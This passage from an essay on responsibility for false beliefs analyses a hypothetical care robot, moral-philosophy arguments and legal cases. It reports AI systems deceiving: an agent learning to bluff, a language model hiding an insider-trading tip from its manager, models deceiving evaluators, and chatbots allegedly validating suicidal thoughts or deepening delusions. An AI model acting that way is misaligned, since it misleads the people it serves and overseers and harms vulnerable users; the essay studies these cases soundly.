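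In Sahbane and colleagues' experiments, a system learned to bluff without anyone programming it to. They trained $S$ in the war game by rewarding it according to the payoffs. With no safeguards, $S$ learned to defend even when it was weak. When they removed its ability to influence $T$ during training, it learned the honest strategy of retreating when weak, so the bluff came from the effect that defending had on $T$.

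(This safeguard also blocks useful communication. In a second game, $S$ could earn points only by influencing what $T$ bet on, and under the same restriction it learned nothing. The researchers got better results by checking each new strategy against the definition of deception and rejecting only the deceptive ones.)

It is harder to show anything similar for language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model managed a fictional stock portfolio, received a profitable insider tip, and was under pressure from a manager to improve results. It sometimes hid the real reason for its trade, and wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to insider trading. Shkolnikov points out that the experimenters supplied the role and the objective. In his view, someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the deceptive strategy comes from the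 script.

Shkolnikov tested two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, in a similar scenario, and varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. If she knew, concealing it could not mislead her. The preference for concealment was higher when she did not know, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. These figures are averages across positive and negative wordings of the question, and the effect was much larger with positive wording (59 and 25 points) than with negative wording (8 and 1).

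This experiment is similar to Ward and colleagues' test for intention because it tests whether the system would behave differently if it could not change what the other person thought. Both models did, though Qwen only barely when the wording was negative. This is some evidence that the models concealed information partly because doing so would mislead the manager.

In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave both models several prompts. One supplied an objective and circumstances in which concealment would help, and another added instructions on how to conceal the tip. The instructions raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment so far shows that a model has a deceptive objective of its own, since the prompt or the training data could always have supplied it.

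An agent may be the author of a deception even if its aims and skills came from others. Suppose a company tells a clerk to protect its share price, and he decides to do so by lying to a journalist. The company gave him the aim, and he no doubt learned how to lie from other people, but he is still an author of the deception because he chose the lie for its effect. A robot that has learned to keep residents safe by telling them that shops are shut is more like this clerk than like someone reading from a script. The comparison is imperfect, because the clerk understands what he is doing and could refuse, but those facts mostly affect how much we should blame him.

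An alternative is to look for intention in a system's design. Starace and colleagues do this when they call an outcome intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. But they also describe models that deceived evaluators although no researcher had made deception an objective. If intention exists only in the design, those models did not intend to deceive, so they did not deceive anyone under the definition that Starace and colleagues adopt from Ward.

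*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* suggests a way round this, because it holds that deceptive behaviour needs only the function of misleading, not an intention to mislead. If we extend this to machines, training could supply the function. The robot's statement about the pharmacy would be deceptive if the robot had kept the habit of saying such things *because* they misled residents into staying at home, whether or not anyone at the company knew.

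Learned behaviour therefore weakens the instrument view of who authors a deception. A company can build and train a robot without being the author of every deception it learns. Whether the robot is then the author depends on how much more we require of an author than producing a useful effect on the listener. The causes of Ana's belief are easier to identify, and include both the company's choices and the robot's statement. Both would also have been causes if the robot had only misread the timetable and nobody had deceived her.

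## Does merely contributing to a belief reduce moral responsibility for it?

Ana believed the robot and went a night without her heart tablets. The company that built it might reply that the robot only contributed to her belief, so the company is less responsible for what followed. This argument depends on the idea that each bad result comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so any responsibility Ana bears reduces the company's.

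One person's blame for a belief doesn't shrink just because someone else is also to blame. Compensation works differently, because when a court divides it between two wrongdoers, one pays less if the other pays more. Suppose a nurse lies to Ana about the pharmacy because the nurse doesn't feel like walking there. Ana could easily have checked by phone, and we may criticise her for not doing so. But it would be odd for the nurse to plead that Ana was gullible, and odder still if the plea worked better the more gullible Ana was. What the nurse did, knew and wanted is the same whether or not Ana was careless.

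Adding a second liar leads to a similar result. If blame were a fixed quantity, the nurse could halve hers by getting a colleague to tell Ana the same lie. (Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would fall to 1/2 for each of them, but it is not a measure of blame.)

The company could argue instead that believing is something Ana does, and that people are responsible only for their own actions, as the philosopher Marya Schechtman has claimed. But Blomberg argues that one agent can be blameworthy for another's free and intentional action. If that is right, it is hard to see why an agent couldn't also be blameworthy for another's beliefs, which people mostly don't choose.

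### Responsibility without causing

A stronger version of the excuse is that the robot did not cause the belief at all, so nobody is responsible for the belief because of what the robot did. Many philosophers accept the underlying principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if something she did or failed to do caused it. The principle explains some cases well. If a man shoots at his enemy and misses just as a sniper kills the enemy, the man is responsible for trying to kill him but not for his death.

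Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, argues that the principle is false. In her main example, a dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each knows what he is supposed to do, and each decides to go on reading his magazine. In a second version, only one worker is present. A machine should press the other button, but the button jams. He doesn't know this, and again he goes on reading. The argument has four steps:

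1. When both workers fail to press, each is responsible for the explosion.
2. When the other button jams, the lone worker's failure to press does not cause the explosion.
3. What a worker's failure causes does not depend on whether a person or a machine was in charge of the other button.
4. So in the first version, neither worker's failure caused the explosion, although each worker is responsible for it.

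Sartorio defends the first step by arguing that, if it were false, each worker would escape responsibility because the other had also behaved badly. Two wrongs that together led to an explosion would then cancel out. The lone worker in the second version is to blame for not trying, but he was lucky that pressing his button would have achieved nothing.

The second step is easier to doubt. The leak and one unpressed button were enough for an explosion, so under the NESS test, which counts a necessary element of a sufficient set as a cause, each unpressed button was a cause in both versions. Sartorio accepts that theories of this kind probably imply this, but thinks they would then count too many things as causes. She imagines a drowning child whom only a very fast boat could have saved. Nobody had built one, and the engine, wood and steel were all missing. If one unpressed button is a cause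 of the explosion, then the engine manufacturer's failure to supply an engine is a cause of the child's death, and so is the absence of every other part.

A defender of the NESS test can accept this and say that these are causes nobody would bother to mention, like the oxygen around a match. The dispute is hard to settle, but the excuse fails either way. If the objection succeeds, each worker's failure was a cause even though it made no difference on its own. If it does not, people can be responsible for things they did not cause.

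*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) raises a more general worry about giving up the causal condition. When we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that her actions and intentions help to explain why it happened. Without that assumption, the purpose of assigning responsibility is unclear. Sartorio's replacement principle partly answers this worry. It holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she is responsible for *something* that caused it. The workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each worker is responsible for that joint failure. Sartorio does not fully explain why the lone worker is not equally responsible for the combined failure of his button and the jammed one, and says that doing so would require a theory of moral luck.

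A supporter of the contribution claim may insist that only the whole set of conditions, including Ana's trust and her lack of other evidence, caused her belief. Even then, the nurse meets the condition in Sartorio's principle. She knew that Ana trusted her and supplied the one thing that was missing, so she is responsible for the set being complete. Sartorio presumes that responsibility also requires other things, such as being able to foresee the result, but the nurse foresaw and intended Ana's belief.

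### What makes a speaker more or less to blame

If being one contributor among several does not determine how much blame someone deserves, other facts must. A nurse who reads out opening hours that the pharmacy misprinted deserves no blame. A nurse who guesses the hours and presents the guess as fact deserves some. A nurse who lies deserves more, and more still if she knows that Ana will run out of heart tablets that night.

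Responsibility also depends on how much of the hearer's evidence the speaker controls. If a stranger at the bus stop misinforms Ana, she will probably hear the truth from someone else soon. If the robot is her only source of news, whoever decides what it tells her also decides whether she can discover the mistake. The hearer's vulnerability matters for a similar reason. Ana's carelessness did not reduce the nurse's blame, and the lie would be worse if the nurse knew Ana had dementia.

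Finally, an influence may help a person's judgement or impair it. Showing Ana the timetable and answering her questions leaves her better able to decide for herself. Someone who instead keeps her awake until she agrees impairs her judgement, and can be blamed for doing so even if what she ends up believing is true.

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested how some of these facts affect people's judgements. They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each. Every participant read one of six stories in which a first agent or object leads a second to bring about someone's death. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast at an outdoor bistro when something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric falls backwards, hits his head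 and dies.

The researchers varied what fell and why. The versions ranged from the most innocent, in which a pigeon drops a nut, to the most sinister, in which a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill that makes the businessman desperate to kill someone. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each party was morally responsible, acted freely, deserved blame and caused the death, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

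The seventh experiment is the most relevant here. The first agent always planned the death, but either worked through the second agent's ordinary reasoning or bypassed it. In the bistro story, the tourist dropped either the drugged pill or a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than let the coffee scald him. These are the average ratings when the second agent meant to kill:

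| How the first agent exerted influence | First agent's responsibility | Second agent's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Through the second agent's reasoning | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| By bypassing it | 6.50 | 3.63 |

People hold someone much less responsible when a manipulator bypasses that person's judgement. But leaving the person's judgement intact only slightly reduces the responsibility they assign to the manipulator, who still scores 5.90. Participants were willing to give both agents high scores, so they did not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between the two.

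They did make some trade-off between the two. In the sixth experiment, when the first agent foresaw the death without intending it, his average rating was 5.74 if the second agent did not intend it either and 5.13 if the second agent did, even though the first agent's own conduct was the same. The company hopes for this kind of reduction, but it was small, and the ratings do not show that it is fair.

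Participants also rated whether the first agent *caused* the second to act. Agreement averaged 6.15 when the influence bypassed the second agent's judgement and 5.40, still between "somewhat agree" and "agree", when it worked through that judgement. These ratings don't support the idea that influence stops being causal once it passes through another person's reasoning. However, the stories are about killing rather than belief, and few real conversations resemble them.

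### Foreseeing a false belief without intending it

Intention made a large difference in these experiments. In the fifth, the second agent's average rating was 5.65 if he meant to cause the death and 3.81 if he only foresaw it. If people judge companies in the same way, they will be fairly lenient toward a developer that knows its system will mislead some users but does not want it to.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks moral theory has been too lenient about such cases. In *The Moral Neglect of Negligence* (2016), she argues that negligence can be a serious moral wrong and challenges the habit of ranking it well below intentional wrongdoing. In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers* (2019), she applies this to false beliefs. Lawyers who deal with deception often recognise *negligent deception*, in which someone misleads another person through lack of care. Shiffrin urges philosophers,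 who have concentrated on deception as a form of manipulation, to recognise it too.

She adds that negligent deception may be wrong even where intentional deception about the same information would be permissible. A surprise party may be an example. Ana's friends may deliberately let her think that nothing is happening on Saturday, because the party justifies misleading her. But if a friend responsible for her diary carelessly tells her that Saturday is free, and she misses her sister's visit, nothing justifies misleading her.

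A speaker who is misunderstood is not always negligent. When Steffi mentioned a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" and Paul thought of the wrong Lewis, she may have had no reason to expect it. But if she knew that Paul loved the Narnia books and had never heard of David Lewis, she should have added a first name. Shiffrin holds that to distinguish such cases, we must consider how people in a relationship depend on one another for knowledge, and when that dependence makes one of them responsible for what is in the other's mind.

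Advertising shows how such a responsibility can arise between strangers. John McCall suggests in "Deceptive Advertising" that an advertiser can be responsible for a false impression it did not intend, if the impression was predictable. For example, a shop that announces a "half-yearly sale" can expect some customers to think that everything is half price. *Deceptive Advertising and Taking Responsibility for Others* defends American law for sometimes making advertisers responsible for consumers' mistakes. It describes this as a division of moral labour, in which shoppers who can trust labels are free to spend their time on things they care about more. On this view, protecting people from their own mistakes need not imply that they are too foolish to look after themselves.

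The argument also applies to Ana's robot. A care robot is useful only if residents can rely on what it tells them about ordinary matters, so a company that sells one invites them not to check. It cannot then reasonably blame Ana for not checking. If the company's own tests showed that the robot misreads one holiday timetable in fifty, and the company sold it anyway, it knowingly took that risk, which is closer to recklessness than negligence.

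### Whom people blame when a robot lies

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) examined whether people judge robots by the same standards as human speakers. Kneer recruited 399 Americans online and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who thinks the manager is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her. He tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Ken is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. In half the stories the manager is in her office, and in the other half she has gone out without Ken knowing, so what he says happens to be true.

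When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human. They blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true, although Ken had tried to mislead the guest either way.

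Kneer warns that if people blame a robot for lying, they may put too little blame on the humans who use it, for example in deceptive marketing or a political smear campaign. He reports that his recent work with Michael Stuart found that blame does shift this way. But in his study of Ken, he asked participants only how much blame Ken deserved, so the result does not show whether they would have preferred to blame the hotel or the robot's manufacturer.

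In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 participants whether anyone besides the robot in a story had engaged in deception. Each participant read one of three stories, which correspond to Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. In the first, a care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot working in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, though it cannot feel anything. Participants also rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

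| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called the robot's behaviour deceptive | Named no deceiver besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 78.6% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 19.9% |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 75.3% |

On average, people approved of the lie to Maria, and many justified it as a way of sparing her pain. They strongly disapproved of the filming, and it was the only case in which most of them held anyone besides the robot responsible. A press summary, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024), reports that people usually blame third parties such as developers for unacceptable deceptions, but the counts do not quite support this. In the filming story, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the property, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator.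 In the story about soreness, where people also disapproved, three-quarters named nobody else.

A likely explanation is that participants asked whose purpose the deception served. Secret filming in a rented house has an obvious beneficiary, while nobody clearly gains when a robot grumbles about a couch. If so, people may overlook a developer whose system misleads users as a by-product of its design, since there is no villain with a motive to notice. (The question was also about who else deceived, not who was to blame, and someone may blame a careless programmer without calling him a deceiver.)

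### Can there be a false belief that nobody answers for?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could create a gap in responsibility, and the argument applies to any system that learns. The programmers did not choose the particular act and could not have predicted it. The people who use the system did not control it once it was running. Blaming the machine is inappropriate because it makes no sense to punish it. So if a robot has taught itself to keep residents indoors by telling them that shops are shut, perhaps nobody deserves blame for Ana's false belief.

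Kneer's participants were quite willing to blame a robot, but this does not close the responsibility gap. A robot cannot apologise, compensate Ana or care about her complaint, and blaming it might distract people from those who can.

The main reply is that although developers may not control each sentence a system produces, they do control what to reward in training, how much to test the system and whether to release it. They also need not foresee a particular falsehood to be responsible for it. In Sartorio's account, it is enough that a person could or should have foreseen an outcome of that *type*. Anyone who rewards a robot for preventing falls and never checks whether what it says is true should expect that it may mislead residents somehow.

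This reply does not cover cases where a company takes every reasonable precaution and a system still misleads people in a way no one could have expected. Perhaps nobody is to blame in such cases, as when a carefully tested medicine has an unforeseeable side effect. This is a gap in responsibility only for those who assume that every harm must be someone's fault. It also tends to be temporary, because once residents start to complain, the company knows about the problem and has to decide whether to leave the robot running.

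### One percentage point of ten million people

Responsibility is easiest to overlook when a tiny influence reaches a huge audience. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and even without it, 30% of them would wrongly believe that a certain painkiller is safe to take with alcohol. If the chatbot's vague answers raise that figure to 31%, 100,000 more people hold the false belief.

No one can identify the extra believers. If the chatbot dissuaded nobody, the chance that any given believer holds the belief because of the chatbot is 100,000 out of 3.1 million, or about 3%. So if one of them falls ill, the company can truthfully say that she would probably have believed it anyway. It can say the same about each of the 3.1 million, but it cannot say that all of them would have believed it anyway, because 100,000 would not have.

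The company is therefore responsible for the 100,000 as a group, even if it need not admit to any particular person that it misled her. It would be strange if a harm disappeared because it was spread across many people. Other causes of stomach aches don't excuse a baker who knowingly puts a contaminated ingredient into ten million loaves and makes one customer in a hundred ill. If the chatbot also corrects many false beliefs, that may justify offering it, but not leaving in a fault that the company could easily have fixed.

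Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Suppose ten chatbots all give the same vague answer and most people consult more than one, so that correcting any single chatbot would change almost nobody's mind. Each company can say that its product made no difference. Sartorio (2023) discusses cases like this, in which people who are not coordinating make a difference together although none makes one alone. She thinks they are clearly responsible for the outcome, but finds it puzzling how their individual causal contributions could explain why. In this case, the excuse looks no better than that of the two workers at the chemical plant, because each company's excuse depends on the others having been just as careless.

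Companies are also better able than their users to foresee and control a chatbot's effects on belief, which suggests that they bear more of the responsibility. A user cannot notice that a chatbot has shifted opinion by one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 31%, a randomised trial would need about 33,000 people in each group. That is a very large study for a university, but less than 1% of this chatbot's users. The company could run the trial by giving some users a clearer answer and then asking everyone in the trial a question. If it has good reason to suspect a problem and chooses not to look, it is also responsible for its ignorance.

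## How does the law treat those who helped to produce a belief?

Suppose Ana went to hospital because she missed her heart tablets that night, and she sues the company that built the robot. The company would gain little by proving that the robot only contributed to her belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several factors were each needed to produce a harm, a wrongdoer who supplied one of them is commonly liable for the whole harm.

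The company would have a better chance with other arguments. Besides passing the but-for test, the defendant's act usually has to be a "proximate" cause of the harm. This requirement excludes harms that are too remote, freakish or coincidental. Lawyers disagree about whether it concerns causation at all or is a matter of policy.

### One inducement among several

The tort of deceit is the civil wrong that most closely fits a lie. The speaker must make a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, and must intend someone to act on it. That person must then act on it and suffer a loss.

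The leading English case on how far the statement must have caused the victim's act is the Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, decided in 1885. A company's directors issued a prospectus inviting people to lend it money. The prospectus said the loan would pay for alterations to the company's buildings, for horses and vans, and for developing the supply of fish. In fact the directors wanted the money to pay pressing debts. Edgington lent some, but he mistakenly thought the loan gave him a charge on the company's property, which would have let him recover his money from that property if the company failed to pay. Nothing in the prospectus supported this belief, and he admitted that he would not have lent the money without it.

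The directors argued that Edgington's own mistake was the real reason he lent. All three judges rejected the argument. Lord Justice Bowen held that a false statement need not be the only cause of what the victim does, as long as it "materially contributed to his so acting". Lord Justice Fry accepted that both Edgington's mistake and the directors' false statement had induced him to lend, and held the directors liable for their statement.

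The directors' defence closely resembles the argument from insufficiency. They argued that they had not caused the victim's act because he would not have acted without something he had supplied himself. The judges agreed that he would not have acted without it, but held that the directors could still have caused his act.

They also had to decide whether the prospectus had influenced Edgington at all. He swore that it had, and the trial judge believed him. Bowen added that anyone lending money first asks what it is for, so it would have been extraordinary if the answer had made no difference. Courts often reason this way. Once a claimant proves that a lie was likely to influence people and that he did what the liar wanted, judges readily infer that it influenced him.

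The law is less clear on how small the influence can be. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016), Lord Clarke quoted an Australian judge who thought it enough if a statement played "even only a minor part" in the victim's decision. He also quoted an earlier ruling that courts should not compare the importance of the causes. But he acknowledged that the authorities conflict on what a liar must prove to escape liability. On one version, the liar must show that the lie played no part in the decision, and on another, only that it did not play a determinative part.

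These tests could give different results if Ana had heard the same thing from the pharmacy by text message. The robot's lie might then have contributed to her decision to stay at home without determining it. Choosing between the tests therefore partly means deciding whether contribution is enough or the but-for test must be met. Lord Clarke did not have to choose in *Hayward*, because the lie had obviously made a difference.

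### Must the victim believe the lie?

Colin Hayward injured his back at work in 1998 and claimed more than £419,000. His employer's insurer, Zurich, suspected from video footage that he was exaggerating but could not prove it, and settled the claim for about £135,000 in 2003. Two years later, his neighbours reported that he had recovered at least a year before the settlement. A judge decided that the claim had been worth £14,720.

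The people who handled the case for Zurich did not believe Hayward, but they settled because they thought a court might. The lower appeal court held that Zurich therefore could not undo the settlement, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Clarke held that belief is not a separate requirement of deceit, although someone who disbelieves a statement may find it hard to show that it induced them to act.

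This seems to conflict with the Privy Council's *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025), in which Lord Leggatt said that deceiving someone means, in part, causing them to believe the statement. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Hayward's lies succeeded by causing Zurich to believe that a judge might accept his story, though not to believe the story itself. The trial judge pointed out that Hayward must have wanted Zurich to believe a judge might accept it.

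The 2025 case also concerned beliefs that people hold without thinking about them. Bidzina Ivanishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, put about $750 million into two life insurance policies on the advice of his relationship manager at Credit Suisse, who was defrauding him. By recommending the policies, the manager implied that he did not intend to manage the money fraudulently. Bermuda's Court of Appeal held that Ivanishvili's claim in deceit failed because he gave no evidence that this implied message had ever crossed his mind.

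The Privy Council held that a victim need not be aware of the message. A seller who covers up dry rot deceives the buyer precisely because the buyer doesn't know that anyone has covered anything up. Slaughter and May's *Implications of Ivanishvili for securities litigation* gives another of Lord Leggatt's examples, a waiter who simply assumes that a customer who orders a meal means to pay for it. (Ivanishvili's claim in deceit still failed, because he had brought it too late under Georgian law.)

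This ruling is relevant to companies that make chatbots. Lord Leggatt rejected the idea that a person must be acting *either* on her own assumption *or* in reliance on what someone conveyed to her. Ana probably assumes, without thinking about it, that the robot would not tell her the pharmacy was shut unless it had checked. A supporter of the contribution claim could say that this assumption is Ana's own and that the robot did not put it there. But if the company knowingly exploited the assumption, the fact that it was hers would not be a defence.

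### Careless victims and indirect victims

The victim's carelessness is not a defence to deceit either. Lord Clarke held that the victim has no duty to be careful, suspicious or diligent, and quoted a judge who said in 1895 that any duty to inquire was certainly not owed to the person who had committed the fraud. The Law Gazette's *Banking law* reports that in 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, refused to let the victim's carelessness reduce the damages for a fraudulent statement. In an ordinary negligence claim, a court can reduce damages for that reason. So if the company had lied to Ana through the robot, her failure to telephone the pharmacy would not matter, but if it had only failed to test the robot properly, she might recover less.

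Murphy argues in *Misleading Appearances in the Tort of Deceit* that courts have no sound basis in principle for ignoring a victim's carelessness before the deceit. They still require her to take reasonable steps afterwards to limit her loss. He thinks this requirement and the usual rule of reducing damages for carelessness reflect the same concern, that people should not recover losses that result from unreasonably failing to look after themselves.

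One possible reply is that a victim's knowledge changes when she discovers the truth. While Ana believes the robot, her failure to go to the pharmacy is what the lie was meant to produce. If she learns the next morning that the pharmacy is open and still does not go, the lie no longer explains why. The Privy Council reasoned similarly about Ivanishvili's separate claim for breach of contract. The insurer argued that his later losses were his own fault because he could have moved the money once the fraud came to light. The judges held that the insurer had to prove he had voluntarily left the money there *knowing* that nobody was managing it as agreed, and that it had not done so. Hart and Honoré's rule that ignorance makes an act less than fully voluntary works well here, though it was a poor guide to how Ana formed her belief.

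But the reply does not fully answer Murphy. Some victims ignore obvious warnings before they know the truth, and one could think they should bear part of the loss while still blaming the liar just as much.

In one respect, a claim for deceit requires more than a loss caused by a lie. Murphy points out that the claimant must have relied on the lie herself. In one American case, a man lost his job because someone had told his employer lies about him. He could not sue for fraud because the lies had deceived his employer, not him. In another, an art dealer lied to a married couple about who had painted a picture, and the wife's mother paid for it as an anniversary present. The mother's claim for fraud also failed.

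Similarly, if Ana's son lost a week's wages looking after her, he could not sue for deceit, although the lie was a but-for cause of his loss. Murphy defends this requirement. He holds that deceit wrongs the person whose decision the liar interfered with, and that losing money as a result does not make someone else a victim of that wrong. Like the contribution claim, his view makes the hearer's judgement central, but it treats interference with that judgement as a reason to hold the speaker liable.

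### Rules that do not need a believer

Some rules against deception apply even if nobody believed the deceptive claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, follows a standard from its own policy statement (FTC, 1983). As the FTC (2016) restated it, a business deceives consumers if what it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable person in their situation. The point must also be material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide. The trade publication FI Showroom explains that the government therefore does not have to prove that an advertisement actually misled anyone.

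Unlike the ordinary verb "deceive", the FTC's standard does not require success, so the agency can act before a false advertisement has deceived anyone. The standard still depends on causation, because a claim is likely to mislead people only if it is likely to cause false beliefs. It requires a prediction about how the claim would affect reasonable consumers in general, rather than a finding about what happened to a particular person, and a randomised trial can help to make that prediction.

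Other rules demand more of the claimant than deceit does. Under UK securities law, investors can claim compensation if a company's published information misled them, but Slaughter and May note that their reliance on it must have been reasonable. Ana's carelessness would not matter in deceit, but an investor's might defeat his claim. This difference reflects how lawmakers chose to divide risk between companies and investors, and it would be odd to conclude from it that company reports cause beliefs only in sensible readers.

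### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is unusual in setting out a causal chain from an AI system to a harm. It bans placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
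3. They thereby cause someone to take a decision that he or she "would not have otherwise taken".
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is a but-for test, so the system need not be the only cause of the decision. A company could not escape the ban by showing that the user's loneliness or trust also contributed. The Act's preamble allows for distortion that results from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control, but this helps a company only if those factors were responsible for the distortion.

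The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in the same month, show how it interprets the article. The Commission looks for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique, the distortion of behaviour and the harm. This is less demanding than proving that a particular person would have decided differently, and it suits a regulator judging a system used by millions. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to decide for themselves.

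Like Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, Article 5 concerns decisions. It does not mention belief, so a robot that convinced Ana of a harmless falsehood would not break the rule. But a robot that used a subliminal technique to make her refuse her tablets might break it, even if all her beliefs were true.

A robot that had learned to keep residents indoors by falsely telling them that shops were shut would be a harder case. The company could say that it had not purposefully deceived anyone. But the article applies to techniques that the system deploys, and covers their effects as well as their objectives. According to the guidelines, a system may also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The company's best argument would probably be that missing a trip to the shops is not significant harm, but that argument would fail if residents were running out of medicine.

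### A false statement that its reader did not believe

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in the US state of Georgia in May 2025, was a defamation case. Defamation law protects people's reputations, so the claimant complains about what other people might come to believe about him and need not have believed anything himself.

A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl had a copy of the lawsuit, soon found that the accusation was false, and did not publish it.

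The court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Riehl had not believed the output and a reader in his position could not reasonably have taken it as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. Belief mattered to the result, but OpenAI could have won on these other grounds alone.

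Riehl, like Ana's neighbour, did not form the false belief, so the court did not need to decide whether ChatGPT would have caused it or only contributed to it. Zurich did not believe Hayward either, but it lost money because of his lies, whereas Walters lost nothing because of the false output.

### Suicide and the user's own act

The suits over suicide raise the argument from freedom much more directly. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death, but they make exceptions, for example if the wrong caused the mental illness that led to the suicide.

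In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February. Garcia alleged that the app was designed to seem human, that it drew him into an intense and sexualised relationship with a chatbot, and that this led to his death. Her causal argument was mainly about the product's design and its effect on a child over months, and much less about whether he believed any particular statement.

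When the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, they argued most prominently that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue and declined to hold, at that point, that the output was protected speech. The defendants could still have argued at trial that Setzer's own act had intervened. But in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided what caused his death.

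Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. On their account, the chatbot affected both his reasons for acting and his chances of getting help.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. It also argued that his misuse of the product had "caused or contributed to" the harm. At the end of 2025, no court had ruled on these arguments.

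The two verbs in that defence have different legal effects. If Adam's conduct only *contributed* to his death, ChatGPT may have contributed as well, just as Edgington's mistake and the prospectus both led him to lend. Adam's contribution could reduce the damages, but it would not defeat the claim. To defeat it, OpenAI would have to show that the chatbot made no difference, or that Adam's act broke the causal link.

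According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's voluntary act breaks the causal link only if the person also acts independently of any motive that the defendant supplied. If the Raines can prove that ChatGPT strengthened their son's wish to die, his act was not independent in that sense. OpenAI's evidence about his earlier thoughts of suicide is relevant because it suggests that the motive came from elsewhere.

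But that evidence would not settle the matter. The encyclopedia also describes the common-law maxim that a wrongdoer must take his victim as he finds him. A person who was already vulnerable can recover for harm that a more robust person would not have suffered, though he must still show that the defendant's conduct made a difference.

### Suits over delusions

More lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, some alleging that ChatGPT had caused delusions. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, alleges that over several weeks it convinced him he had discovered an enormously important mathematical theory. He says he repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and the chatbot assured him that it was. He gave up the belief after consulting another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

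If this account is accurate, Brooks has better evidence of causation than most people who come to believe something false. The conversations record his doubts and the replies that overcame them. His questions make it hard to argue that he failed to use his judgement. OpenAI could say that he chose to continue the conversation and accept the answers, but his acceptance depended partly on what the chatbot told him.

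In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued over her killing by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed and deepened his delusion that she was part of a conspiracy against him. A deliberate killing by another person is normally the clearest example of an intervening act, so this may be the hardest of these cases to win on causation. The estate would have to argue that Soelberg's delusion left him unable to act as a responsible agent, or that the chatbot supplied part of his motive.

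Adams never relied on what ChatGPT told her son, so on Murphy's account her estate could not win a claim for deceit. It sued instead for negligence and for a defective product, claims that do not require the person harmed to have relied on what was said. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable to Brooks or to the estate.

### When the distinction changes the result

The difference between causing and contributing matters most when a claimant cannot show that she would have acted differently without the defendant. Suppose ten chatbots gave Ana the same false advice about a painkiller and she followed it. In a negligence claim against one of the companies, she would struggle to meet the but-for test because the other nine chatbots would have misled her anyway. A court might avoid this problem by using something like the NESS test. If the company had lied, she could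 sue in deceit and argue, as Edgington did, that its statement was one of her real inducements.

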